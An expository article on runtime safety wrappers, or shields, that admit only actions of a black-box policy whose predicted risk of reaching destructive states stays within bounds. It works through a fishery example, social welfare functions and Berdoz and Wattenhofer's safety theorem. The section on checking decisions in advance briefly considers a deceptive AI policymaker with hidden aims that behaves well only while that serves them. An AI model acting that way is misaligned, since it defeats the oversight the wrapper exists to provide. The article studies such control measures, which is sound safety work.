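# Safe policies with a bounded probability of destructive states: wrapping a black-box policy in probabilistic guarantees

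## Policies, wrappers and the states to be avoided

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state of the world, the probability of taking each available action. Many recent policies have a large language model at their core. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the usual construction as a fixed language model plus a harness, which is software that runs the programs the model writes and feeds the results back to it as input. Such agents already delete files and send payments. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) starts from a more ambitious case, an agent that sets tax rates and public spending.

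Such a policy is a black box because anyone can observe its outputs but nobody can verify its aims. Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue that a society would distrust it for the same reasons it would distrust a human politician with hidden motives and no track record. They also object to the usual way of testing for good behaviour, in which a system passes until testers catch it misbehaving. That may be adequate where people can undo mistakes, but it detects misbehaviour too late where a single bad action can outweigh all the benefits.

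A wrapper, which some papers call a shield or a filter, is a mechanism between the policy and its environment that lets some proposed actions through and blocks the others. It works without an understanding of the policy because it uses the current state, the proposed action and some knowledge of what that action does. A file system, for example, responds to a delete command in the same way whoever issued it. If the actions that pass are safe enough in whatever order and combination a policy might choose them, the safety argument does not depend on the policy's aims. Unlike constrained training, which builds a safety limit into the way a policy learns, a wrapper does not require access to the training. It does require a description of the environment, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer say plainly that nobody can vouch for an agent whose actions have unknown consequences.

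The idea predates language models. In the 1980s, control theorists were designing supervisors for discrete systems, with logical rather than probabilistic guarantees. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, traces shields to 2015 work on games between a system and a hostile environment. Alshiekh and colleagues brought them to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield depends only on the learner's observed behaviour, a simplified model of the environment and a specification of what counts as safe, not on the internals of the learning algorithm. Jansen and colleagues added probabilities in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018). Berdoz and Wattenhofer applied the idea to social decisions, and Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates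 for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, applied it to language-model agents whose tool calls may be irreversible.

### A fishery as a decision process

In a hypothetical fishery, a policy proposes a quota once a year. The fish stock is healthy, depleted or collapsed, and a collapsed stock never recovers.

| Stock | Quota | Catch this year | Next year healthy | Next year depleted | Next year collapsed |
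|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy | small | 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Healthy | large | 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Depleted | none | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Depleted | small | 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Depleted | large | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Collapsed | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table is a complete Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s (the catch), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), one for each possible next state s′. "Markov" means that next year's stock is assumed to depend only on this year's stock and quota, not on earlier years. Most of the guarantees in this field rest on this strong assumption.

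To compare policies one has to weigh this year's catch against later ones. The usual device is a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which multiplies a reward t years away by γ^t. The value function of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of its rewards from state s onwards:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The action value Q is the same sum when the first action is a and the policy π takes over afterwards:

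Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summed over the next states s′

With γ at 0.9, a policy that chooses a large quota when the stock is healthy and none when it is depleted has a value of 65.1 from a healthy stock and 52.2 from a depleted one. No other policy does better from either state, so these are also the optimal values. The optimal value from a collapsed stock is zero. In a depleted year, the large quota brings in the most fish but has the lowest action value, at 28.5 (5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 52.2), compared with 46.6 for a small quota and 52.2 for none. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use optimal values to define a safe policy, by asking how well the best possible policy could still do after each action.

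The probability of reaching a bad state is a separate quantity. Cano Córdoba gives the textbook definition, which is the probability that a run (one sequence of states and actions) starting from s under policy π enters a given set of bad states within k steps. With collapse as the only bad state and ten years as the limit, four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Value from a healthy stock | Chance of collapse within ten years |
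|---|---|---|
| No quota, ever | 0 | 0 |
| Small when healthy, none when depleted | 36.7 | 0.7% |
| Large when healthy, none when depleted | 65.1 | 3.2% |
| Large every year | 33.7 | 93% |

The policy that fishes as hard as possible every year has nearly the same value as the one with small quotas, but it almost certainly destroys the stock. The values are close because of discounting. At γ = 0.9, a catch seven years away counts for less than half as much as one today. A decent value is therefore poor evidence of safety, which is a reason to bound the chance of ruin separately. That chance also depends on the number of years. Under the policy with the highest value, it rises from 3.2% over ten years to about 31% over a hundred, and to certainty if the fishery runs for ever, because every depleted year brings another 1% chance of collapse.

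### How wrong a world model can be

No real authority has the true table. It has a world model, an estimate of the transition probabilities that it draws from expertise, past data or both. A common measure of the estimate's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For true probabilities p and estimated probabilities q over the same outcomes, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ), summed over the outcomes x

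Suppose a coin lands heads half the time and the model assigns heads a probability of 60%. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020. It would be zero if the model assigned the correct probability.

The divergence is asymmetric in a way that suits questions of safety, because it becomes infinite when a model rules out a rare event that can happen, but stays small when the model gives a small chance to one that never happens. If a second coin lands tails once in a hundred throws and the model rules tails out, the sum contains 0.01 × ln(0.01/0) and the divergence is infinite. If instead the coin never lands tails and the model allows a 1% chance of it, the divergence is only 0.010. Rare events are also easy to overlook. Suppose the fishery's records cover twenty closed seasons with a depleted stock, each with a 1% chance of collapse. The chance that the records contain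 no collapse is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and a model that copied the recorded frequencies would then give collapse a probability of zero.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer turn the divergence into a limit on wrong forecasts. If some quantity f always lies between f_min and f_max, and the divergence is at most d, then the true expected value of f and the value that the model predicts differ by at most

2 (f_max − f_min) √min{ d/2, 1 − e^(−d) }

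For the first coin, with a prize of 1 for heads, the real gap is 0.1 and the formula allows 0.2. When d is infinite, the formula gives twice the whole range of f, which is uninformative. Their d is the largest divergence over all states and actions, so a single overlooked hazard anywhere in the model is enough to make d infinite. They concede that computing d exactly requires the true probabilities, which would make the model unnecessary, and suggest using a conservative estimate instead.

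### Forbidding all risk, or accepting a little

The strictest wrapper blocks every action that has any chance of leading to a bad state, immediately or later. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) describe classical shields this way in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The rule works very well in a deterministic environment. Every state is then either absolutely safe or unsafe, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* notes, and the wrapper only has to keep the run among the safe states. It never blocks a policy that already avoids all harm.

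The strict rule works poorly when outcomes are random, as the fishery example shows. A depleted stock can collapse even in a closed season, so the depleted state is not absolutely safe. The rule must therefore also block any action that might deplete a healthy stock, and even a small quota does that one year in twenty. Of the six choices available before a collapse, the rule allows only leaving a healthy stock alone, so the fishery closes permanently and yields nothing. If the stock starts out depleted, the rule allows no action at all, not even the closed season that gives the fish their best chance.

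Now suppose the wrapper blocks only quotas that carry more than a 5% chance of collapse within the year. It then allows all three quotas when the stock is healthy, and only the closed season when it is depleted. The most dangerous policy possible under this wrapper takes the large quota in every healthy year, which keeps the stock depleted as often as possible and gives a 3.2% chance of collapse within ten years. No policy can exceed that chance, even one designed to cause a collapse. The policy with the highest value uses only allowed quotas, so the wrapper does not reduce its value.

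This example favors the tolerant rule. In a less forgiving fishery, a policy might find an allowed action with the full 5% risk every year, and the chance of collapse within ten years would be 40%. Still, there is a strong case for thinking in degrees of risk when the environment is random. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) makes this case against shields that sort actions into safe and unsafe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds a reason specific to language models. The same request can produce different plans on different occasions, so claims about an agent's safety should be probabilistic. Among the studies it included, the survey found only one that treats safety this way, a system called ProbGuard.

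A wrapper also needs a fallback for when it blocks a proposal. Suppose that in a depleted year the fishery policy proposes a large quota with probability 0.6, a small one with probability 0.3 and none with probability 0.1, and that the wrapper blocks both quotas. The wrapper could then impose a closed season, ask the policy again, or halt and call a human. Baheri and Wei combine the last two for their language models, halting at the fourth blocked proposal in a row. Under that scheme, the fishery policy would end in a halt about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A wrapper can also give the policy a list of admitted actions before it chooses, so that there is nothing to block.

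Baheri and Wei assume that halting is always possible and always safe, apart from any harm that has already happened. This is reasonable for an agent working on files, but much less so for a fishery or a government, where a halt leaves some quota or tax rate in force and events continue. If the fish stock is depleted, even a closed season, the gentlest halt available, still carries the 1% risk.

### What divides the approaches

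Much of the disagreement is over which probability to bound. The fishery example included a 5% limit for one year's decision and a 3.2% risk over a run of ten years. A third possibility is to bound the chance that the calculation itself is wrong because its data happened to be unrepresentative. A limit on one of these probabilities can be mistaken for a limit on another, and the 40% figure shows how much they can differ.

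Designers also disagree about what evidence to use. The 3.2% was calculated from the true table. Without that table, a designer can trust one world model and add a margin for its error, or estimate the probability from logs of past behaviour and treat anything the logs don't cover as dangerous. A more pessimistic designer keeps several models and acts on the worst one that is still plausible.

Making a policy safe in this way lowers its performance by an amount that is hard to predict. Cano Córdoba describes the two extremes. A wrapper that overrides every proposal with the choice of a known safe policy is always correct, but it makes the policy inside pointless. A transparent wrapper preserves performance because it changes nothing, and in general it provides no guarantee. Where a practical wrapper falls between these extremes depends heavily on the quality of the world model. Berdoz and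 Wattenhofer expect a poor model to leave so few verifiably safe actions that the wrapped policy ends up not acting.

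## What makes a state destructive for a society

In the fishery example, collapse was the bad state by definition. The states of a real society don't come labeled, so Berdoz and Wattenhofer derive the labels from people's preferences. They combine these preferences into a single welfare number, add that number up over the future, and call a state destructive if no policy starting there can bring the total up to a threshold ω.

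### From preferences to a number

Suppose a person can compare any two states of society, never ranks them in a circle, and has preferences that do not jump when a state changes slightly. A theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu then guarantees that a utility function u(s) exists, which gives higher numbers to states the person likes more. Any strictly increasing transformation of u, such as doubling every number, represents the same preferences.

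Berdoz and Wattenhofer require every utility to lie between a lowest value U_min, normally above zero, and a highest value U_max. Nobody can be infinitely satisfied or dissatisfied, and people scale their reports to fit the range. Berdoz and Wattenhofer point out that a shared range does not make the reports comparable. Two people who both answer 7 out of 10 may not be equally well off.

Some rule then has to turn everyone's utilities into one ranking of states. They impose five conditions on it:

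- It works for any utilities people might have.
- The ranking of two states does not depend on what other options exist.
- If everyone strictly prefers one state to another, it ranks higher.
- Everyone has equal influence.
- Two sets of reports that carry the same information produce the same ranking.

From these conditions it follows, by a 1980 result of Kevin Roberts, that some function W of the utilities determines the ranking except for ties. An AI agent's own opinion of what is good for people can therefore break a tie and do nothing more. With a few further technical assumptions, W has to be a power mean. For N people and a parameter q other than zero, this is

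W_q(s) = ( (1/N) Σ u_i(s)^q )^(1/q), summed over the N people

At q = 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean, which is the utilitarian rule. As q approaches zero, it becomes the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product of all the utilities, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer label Nash social welfare in their conference slides. As q falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts, which is the egalitarian rule. As q rises towards infinity, only the best-off person counts. This last rule also meets all five conditions, though few people would defend it.

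### Which rules the reports can support

The information in people's reports limits the choice of q. Suppose the fishery supports two people, Anna and Ben. If Ben's trawler takes most of the quota, Ben has a utility of 10 and Anna has 1. If they share the quota, both have 5. The sum is higher when the trawler takes most of the quota, at 11 against 10. The minimum and the geometric mean are higher when they share, at 5 against 1 and 5 against 3.2.

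Without the common range, Anna could multiply all her reports by ten. Her preferences would be the same as before, but the sum would now favour sharing, by 55 to 20. The sum is therefore meaningful only if a unit of Anna's utility is worth the same as a unit of Ben's. If she adds 10 to every report instead, the sum still favours the trawler, but the minimum switches from sharing to the trawler, by 10 to 5, so the minimum requires comparable utility levels. If both of them add 100 to their original reports, the sum still favours the trawler and the minimum still favours sharing, but the geometric mean narrowly switches to the trawler, by 105.4 to 105. The geometric mean therefore requires a utility scale with a true zero.

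Berdoz and Wattenhofer call these possibilities the informational basis of utilities and match each to the rules it allows.

| What the reports reveal | Rules that meet all five conditions |
|---|---|
| Each person's ranking, or strength of feeling on a private scale | None |
| Who is better off than whom, but not by how much | Minimum or maximum |
| Who gains more from a change, but not who is better off | Mean |
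| Both of these | Minimum, maximum or mean |
| Both, with a true zero ("Ben is twice as satisfied as Anna") | Every power mean |

Kenneth Arrow proved the impossibility at the top of the table. If a rule uses only people's rankings, handles every possible set of them, respects unanimity and ignores irrelevant options, then it must copy the ranking of one person, a dictator, which violates equal influence. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle. If one voter ranks the fishery's quotas none, small, large; a second ranks them small, large, none; and a third ranks them large, none, small, then two out of three prefer none to small, two prefer small to large, and two prefer large to none. Rankings don't record how much anyone minds losing, so they offer no fair way to break the cycle. Berdoz and Wattenhofer reply that Arrow's theorem depends heavily on an often unstated assumption that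 nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

The paper's guarantees also require comparing how well off different people are. The theorems cover only finite values of q, which excludes the minimum and the maximum. If we can tell who is better off but not by how much, those two are the only rules available, so no theorem applies. The mean requires comparable units, and every other finite q requires the strongest assumption in the table.

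Comparable units are enough to rank states by their mean, but comparing the mean with a fixed threshold ω also requires people to keep the zero of their scales in place. If Anna adds 2 to every report, the mean for the two of them rises by 1 in every state. The ranking does not change, but a state can now pass the threshold without anyone being better off. Berdoz and Wattenhofer set the informational basis aside as a philosophical question common to all systems that rely on human feedback. That is partly fair, but a system that only ranks options does not need a fixed zero.

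### Adding up the future

With a welfare function in hand, they define a social Markov decision process. It is an ordinary Markov decision process in which a state describes all N people and their surroundings, the actions are the decisions that the society has delegated to the agent, and the reward for an action is the expected welfare of the state that follows it. The expected future discounted social welfare of a policy π, starting from state s, is

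𝒲^π(s) = E[ W_q(s₁) + γW_q(s₂) + γ²W_q(s₃) + … ]

where s₁ is the next state, s₂ the one after it, and so on. This equals the policy's value function when welfare is the reward, so existing results on decision processes carry over. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define an aligned agent as one that always takes the actions that maximise this quantity. With utilities between 1 and 10 and γ at 0.9, it lies between 10 and 100.

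The attainable welfare of a state is the highest value of 𝒲^π(s) that any policy π could achieve from that state. A state is destructive if its attainable welfare is below ω. The sum excludes the current state's own welfare, so a state can be destructive even when current satisfaction is high. Berdoz and Wattenhofer are slightly imprecise about this in their project page summary, where they say that every action of a safe policy keeps social welfare above a threshold. In the formal definition, the threshold applies to attainable welfare rather than current satisfaction.

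Two fishing towns illustrate the difference, with ω at 50. The first has just caught the last of its fish. Its welfare will be 10 this year and next, while the money lasts, then 2 for good, whatever anyone decides. Its attainable welfare is 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 20, or 35.2, where 20 is the discounted value of a permanent 2. This is below ω, so the town is in a destructive state. The second town has closed a depleted fishery and has a welfare of 3. If it keeps the fishery closed this year and next, its welfare will then rise to 8 and stay there. Its attainable welfare is therefore 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 80, or 70.5, which is above ω, so it is not in a destructive state even though its current welfare is lower.

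The definition does not quite match the everyday idea of a state from which a society cannot recover. If the first town had enough money for five good years rather than two, its attainable welfare would rise to 52.8 and it would no longer be in a destructive state, although permanent ruin would be just as certain. A year later, with four good years left, its attainable welfare would be 47.5, and the town would be in a destructive state merely because time had passed. A γ closer to 1 gives more weight to later years. At 0.99, with ω again at half the maximum, the town would need 47 good years before certain ruin to avoid being in a destructive state. However, Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that the sample sizes their theorems require become undesirably large when γ is close to 1.

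A state can also be destructive even if the society later recovers completely. A town that faces ten years at a welfare of 1, followed by 10 forever, has an attainable welfare of only 41.4, which is below the threshold. And because the definition uses an expected value, good possible outcomes can offset bad ones. If a coin toss will give a society either the highest or the lowest possible welfare forever, the expected total is 55, so its state is not destructive, even though it has an even chance of permanent misery.

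### What happens to the worst-off

The welfare function determines whose misery can make a state destructive. In a society of 100 people, where 99 have a utility of 10 and one has a utility of 1, the mean is 9.91, the geometric mean about 9.77 and the minimum 1. At q = −1, the harmonic mean, welfare is 9.17. The one person's utility dominates only when q is strongly negative. At q = −10, welfare is about 1.6.

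If this arrangement is permanent, the discounted totals at γ = 0.9 are ten times as large, at 99.1 under the ordinary mean, 97.7 under the geometric mean and 10 under the minimum. With ω at 50, the state is destructive only under the minimum. Up to 30 of the 100 people could live permanently at a utility of 1 without making the state destructive under the geometric mean, and up to 55 could under the ordinary mean.

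A higher ω would reduce these numbers. But to protect a single person when using the mean, ω would have to exceed 99.1 out of a possible 100, and a society in which everyone lived permanently at 9.9 would then also count as destructive. In a larger society, one person's misery has even less effect on either mean. The minimum avoids this problem, but one person whom no policy can help makes every state destructive, so a wrapper has no safe states to distinguish from destructive ones.

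### Asking some people instead of everyone

A government cannot ask all its citizens about every possible future. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's scheme, the world model generates possible next states, and n assessors, chosen at random from the N people, report their utilities for each one. The welfare of the sample stands in for the welfare of the society. For the ordinary mean, the chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most

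2 exp( −2nε² / [ (1 − n/N)(1 + 1/m)(U_max − U_min)² ] )

where m is the smaller of n and N − n. The bound falls exponentially as n grows, and in a large society it hardly depends on N. This is why opinion polls can be small.

For the minimum, the bound is 1 − n/N. If exactly one person is worst off, the sample gives the right answer only if it includes that person, which happens with probability n/N. If we sample 10 people from the society of 100, there is a 90% chance that they all report 10. The estimated mean is then 10 instead of 9.91, which hardly matters, but the estimated minimum is 10 instead of 1.

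If a society has a million members with utilities between 1 and 10, and the estimate may be off by half a point or more at most 1% of the time, the sampling bounds require roughly these sample sizes.

| Welfare function | People to ask, out of a million |
|---|---|
| Mean (q = 1) | 860 |
| Geometric mean (q = 0) | 6,200 |
| Harmonic mean (q = −1) | 256,000 |
| Minimum | 990,000 |

The two middle figures come from cautious bounds, so smaller samples may well be enough in practice. The minimum rule needs its full sample when one person is much worse off than everyone else, which is why the theorems exclude it. The exclusion also matters morally, because the more a rule protects the worst-off, the more people have to be asked before the guarantee is meaningful.

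All these bounds also assume that everyone has the same chance of being sampled. If prisoners, children or people without an address are harder to reach and also worse off, even a large sample will overstate welfare.

### What people can be expected to report

The framework assumes that the population and its preferences stay constant, so nobody is born or dies, and each person's judgment of a given state never changes. Berdoz and Wattenhofer make this assumption because, they argue, a promise to serve people's future interests is ill-defined if those interests change. They accept that the assumption can be challenged, but respond that it is not clear how to model changing preferences, let alone include them in the analysis.

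That answer is only partly convincing. They cite work by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia in which the state is the full set of people's preferences and shifts with each decision, so changing preferences can be modelled. It is harder to decide which preferences should then measure welfare. If the later ones do, a policy can raise welfare by teaching people to want less. If the earlier ones do, policies will eventually be judged by the preferences of the dead instead of those of the living. Assuming fixed preferences avoids this problem, but the guarantee then doesn't cover an agent that influences what people want, as a government's decisions on schools or broadcasting surely would.

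The assessors' job is also difficult, because they must observe and evaluate entire social states, including hypothetical ones, and most people know little about how life is going for most others. Berdoz and Wattenhofer list this as a practical limitation and suggest extending the analysis to partially observable decision processes, where no one sees the full state. That extension would deal with missing information, but it would not help an assessor who has all the facts and still cannot say how good life would be under an unfamiliar tax system.

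People may also misreport their utilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's appendix lists incentive compatibility, the property that people do best by reporting their true preferences, but they do not include it among the five conditions they impose. Someone who wants to stop a policy could therefore report the lowest possible utility for every state it leads to. In a sample of 860, one such report lowers the mean by at most about a hundredth of a point, but under the minimum rule it would amount to a veto.

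### Who draws the line

People's reports do not determine ω, which can be any number between the lowest and highest possible totals. Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat it as a desired tolerance and give no procedure for choosing it. If ω is the lowest possible total, no state is destructive and the guarantee holds trivially, while a value near the highest makes almost every state destructive. Whoever picks ω, q and γ therefore has considerable power over the result, even if citizens supply all the utilities.

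One alternative is to list the bad outcomes directly instead of using utilities. In Baheri and Wei's work on software agents, engineers define harm using yes-or-no facts about the agent's situation, such as whether an irreversible call has executed. Once a listed harm occurs, that state and every later one are unsafe.

For the fishing towns, the list might have a single entry, the collapse of the stock. The town with five good years left would now count as harmed, because later benefits cannot outweigh a listed event. The slow recovery and the one person in a hundred who lives at the bottom would not count unless the engineers thought to include them. A list is easier to check than a welfare estimate and requires no comparisons between people. It works well for a file system with a handful of disastrous commands, but less well for a society, which can decline in ways that nobody listed beforehand.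 Baheri and Wei's certificate also holds only for a fixed definition of harm, so adding an entry means computing a new certificate.

A second alternative keeps numerical limits but makes an institution answerable for them. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes simulating each candidate policy many times across a range of possible worlds. A policy is admissible if its estimated probability of breaking a constraint is at most ε and its average loss in the worst runs is at most κ. Expected utility is used only to choose among the admissible policies. Duffey calls the two limits "institutional decisions", not objective truths, and accepts that one institution may reject a policy that another finds acceptable. Berdoz and Wattenhofer hold preferences fixed, while Duffey's framework can also vary the values used to judge outcomes. His worked example, however, keeps those values constant.

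That example compares a cautious and an aggressive policy over 20 steps. Conditions start normal and have a 2% chance at each step of turning bad for the rest of the run. The aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step and the cautious one 1.0. Both lose 2 per bad step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when conditions turn bad. A run breaks the constraint if its total utility is −40 or lower. In 200,000 simulated runs of each policy, expected utilities were nearly equal, at 8.8 for the aggressive policy and 8.9 for the cautious one, but the aggressive policy broke the constraint in 7.8% of runs and the cautious one in 2.0%. In the worst 5% of runs, the aggressive policy lost 47.4 on average and the cautious one 37.6.

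Duffey concludes that the cautious policy is admissible and the aggressive one is not, but he gives no values for ε or κ. His conclusion follows if ε is 5% and κ is 40. With ε at 10% and κ at 50, both policies pass, and with ε at 1%, both fail. The choice of −40 as the limit matters just as much. The most the cautious policy can lose is 40, which happens when conditions turn bad at the first step. With a limit of −41, its violation rate would be zero and the aggressive policy's would be about 5.9%.

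He thinks such jumps should be studied rather than treated as a defect, and recommends that institutions test how their decisions change as the limits vary. It would be worth running the same test on ω, which is just as much a value judgement. The test would show how much depends on an institution's choice of ω, but it would not determine which value to choose or give the people affected a say in it.

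## Checking each decision against a model of the world

Once a society has chosen ω, someone must ensure that its policymaker respects it. Voters control human politicians mostly after the fact, by removing or prosecuting those who do harm, which deters the rest. Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue that an AI policymaker needs to be checked beforehand. A deceptive AI agent is still difficult to hold accountable, so the threat of punishment does little to restrain it. They want reliable alignment mechanisms to serve the purpose that transparent elections serve in a democracy.

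A good track record cannot replace checking each decision against a model of the world. Suppose a policy makes one major decision a year and avoids disaster for a hundred years. Even if every decision carried a 3% risk of disaster, this would happen about one time in twenty, so the record is weak evidence against such a risk. It is even weaker evidence if the policy has hidden aims, because the policy may behave well only while doing so serves them. Trying decisions out to see what happens doesn't solve the problem either, because a ruinous decision would do its damage during the trial.

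The remaining option is to predict the consequences of each decision before it takes effect. In their conference slides, Berdoz and Wattenhofer divide the work of government into predicting the effects of each course of action and selecting the best one. Checking decisions in advance separates these tasks, so the policy can select in any way and for any reason, as long as an independent prediction shows that its choice is acceptable. This is the strongest point in favour of their position, because it makes the policy's motives irrelevant. Society must then trust the world model instead, but it can publish a model, compare it with events and correct it, which it cannot do with a hidden motive.

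### Policies that are nearly optimal

A world model that can judge decisions can also make them, and Berdoz and Wattenhofer start with that possibility. They call a policy π probably approximately aligned, with tolerances δ and ε, if for any given state s the inequality

𝒲^π(s) ≥ max 𝒲^π′(s) − ε, with the maximum taken over all policies π′

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Put simply, the policy probably comes within ε of the best achievable welfare. The name echoes "probably approximately correct" learning, a framework that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The word "probably" is there because the policy plans by sampling possible futures and people's opinions of them, and an unlucky sample can lead it to a poor choice.

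Their existence theorem says that a computable policy of this kind exists for any finite q if the world model is accurate enough. With d once more the largest divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, the theorem requires

d < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8 Δ𝒲²)

where Δ𝒲 is the gap between the highest and lowest possible discounted totals. "Computable" means that the amount of work does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. The number of actions has to be finite, which is a mild restriction because a society chooses which decisions to delegate.

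With γ at 0.9 and ε at 10% of the welfare range, the limit is 0.01 × 0.0001 / 8, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. To predict a fair coin toss this accurately, the model would have to put the chance of heads within about 0.025 percentage points of 50%. Estimating that chance by counting heads would take roughly four million tosses to get this close on average. The model has to meet this limit for every action in every state. With γ at 0.99, the limit drops to 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹.

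The limit is so low because the model's errors accumulate both across the planner's forecasts and across its decisions. Here ΔU is U_max − U_min, and d′ is √min{ d/2, 1 − e^(−d) }, the square root in the earlier bound on wrong forecasts. The forecast of next year's welfare can be wrong by up to 2ΔU d′, and the forecast of everything after that by up to 2ΔU d′/(1 − γ). The planner makes such forecasts again for each later year, so the total error in an action value can reach 2ΔU d′/(1 − γ)². A planner that always takes the action with the highest estimate can then lose up to twice that error at each decision. Over an endless series of decisions, the loss can reach 4ΔU d′/(1 − γ)³. Requiring this loss to be less than ε gives the condition in the theorem.

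This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If ε equals the whole welfare range, every policy qualifies, even a random one. Yet at γ = 0.9 the theorem still requires a divergence below 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. A planner may therefore do well with a much worse model, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

The amount of computation is just as serious a problem. Suppose γ is again 0.9, the tolerance is 10%, there are three actions, δ is 1%, the model is perfect and every citizen answers every question. Under the theorem's settings, the planner then looks 64 steps ahead and draws about 60 billion possible next states for each action at each step. The number of calls to the model has more than 700 digits. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say they are not yet concerned with efficiency, and that a better algorithm might reduce the number of samples.

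They are less hopeful about the model's accuracy, which depends on the state of human knowledge. They conclude that near-optimal policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions, since such a policy would only maximise "a dubious approximation of social welfare". They therefore use the black-box policy to find good decisions and the world model only for the easier task of ruling out terrible ones.

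### The definition of a safe policy

Let ω lie between the lowest and highest possible discounted totals, and δ between 0 and 1. A policy π is δ-ω-safe if every action a that it might take, in every state s, satisfies the following condition with probability at least 1 − δ:

E[ sup 𝒲^π′(s′) ] ≥ ω, with the supremum taken over all policies π′

The policy "might take" an action if π(a | s) > 0. The expectation is over the next state s′, which follows the true probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

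The supremum is the attainable welfare of the next state. Every action that the policy takes with positive probability must therefore leave society, on average, in a position from which the best possible policy could still achieve at least ω. Even a rare disastrous action makes a policy unsafe. The policy itself need not achieve ω, and may govern badly for years, provided that a better one could still take over and do well. Good possible outcomes can offset a small chance of ruin, as they can in the definition of destructive states.

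The fishery shows how the definition works when the true probabilities are known. Suppose that welfare equals the catch, γ is 0.9, and ω is 50.

| Stock | Quota | Expected attainable welfare next year | Safe at ω = 50? | Optimal action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 65.1 | yes | 58.6 |
| Healthy | small | 64.5 | yes | 62.1 |
| Healthy | large | 61.3 | yes | 65.1 |
| Depleted | none | 58.0 | yes | 52.2 |
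| Depleted | small | 49.6 | no | 46.6 |
| Depleted | large | 26.1 | no | 28.5 |

All three quotas are safe while the stock is healthy, but only the closed season is safe once the stock is depleted. The definition of safety ignores this year's catch, which appears only in the last column. The wrapper's test relies on that column, and the end of this section discusses the consequences.

### How the wrapper decides what to admit

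The wrapper needs a world model, n assessors and three settings. H is the number of steps it looks ahead, K is the number of sampled states it uses to estimate immediate welfare, and C is the number it uses to estimate later welfare. When the policy is about to act in state s, the wrapper does the following.

1. For each action a, it draws K possible next states from the world model. The assessors report their utilities in each one, and the wrapper combines the reports with the welfare function and averages the results. This gives r̂(s, a), an estimate of immediate welfare.
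2. It draws C possible next states for the same action and repeats the whole procedure from each of them, with one step less to look ahead. It keeps the value of the best action in each sampled state and averages these values.
3. It adds the two results, with the discount, to get Q̂(s, a), an estimate of the optimal action value.
4. It admits the action if Q̂(s, a) ≥ γω + U_max + α, where α is a margin for error.
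5. It sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. If the policy gave no probability to any admitted action, it stops operating.

In symbols, the estimate with h steps to look ahead is

Q̂^h(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + γ × (average of max Q̂^(h−1)(s′, b) over the C sampled states s′)

where the maximum is over the actions b, and Q̂^0 is zero. The method is an adaptation of sparse sampling, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published in 2002. It suits very large state spaces because it examines only the futures that it happens to draw. The original version assumes that the planner knows the true probabilities and rewards. Berdoz and Wattenhofer replace both with estimates and keep track of the resulting error, which most planning methods do not do.

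To rescale the probabilities, the wrapper should divide the probability of each admitted action by Π(s), the total probability that the policy gives to admitted actions. The earlier fishery policy gives probabilities of 0.6 to a large quota, 0.3 to a small one and 0.1 to none. If the wrapper blocks only the large quota, Π(s) is 0.4, and the new probabilities are 0.75 for the small quota and 0.25 for none.

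Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula, in both the preprint and the NeurIPS version, divides by 1 − Π(s) instead. In this example it would give 0.5 and 0.17, which do not add up to one. This must be a mistake, but it does not affect the safety theorem, because the theorem depends only on which actions keep a positive probability. An authority that can see the policy's proposals but not its probabilities can get the correct result by asking for proposals until one is admitted, if each proposal is an independent draw.

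### Why admitted actions are safe

According to Theorem 8 in the paper, the wrapped policy is δ-ω-safe for any black-box policy and any world model. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy because α grows with the model's error, until no decision passes the check.

The proof begins by rewriting the definition. The optimal action value is the immediate welfare plus the discounted attainable welfare of the next state:

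Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ sup 𝒲^π′(s′) ]

An action therefore meets the definition exactly when Q*(s, a) ≥ γω + r(s, a). The wrapper has no access to r(s, a), but r(s, a) cannot exceed the known bound U_max, so any action with Q*(s, a) ≥ γω + U_max is safe. The wrapper also has only an estimate Q̂ of Q*. If the two differ by at most α, any action with Q̂(s, a) ≥ γω + U_max + α is safe, because its true value is at least γω + U_max.

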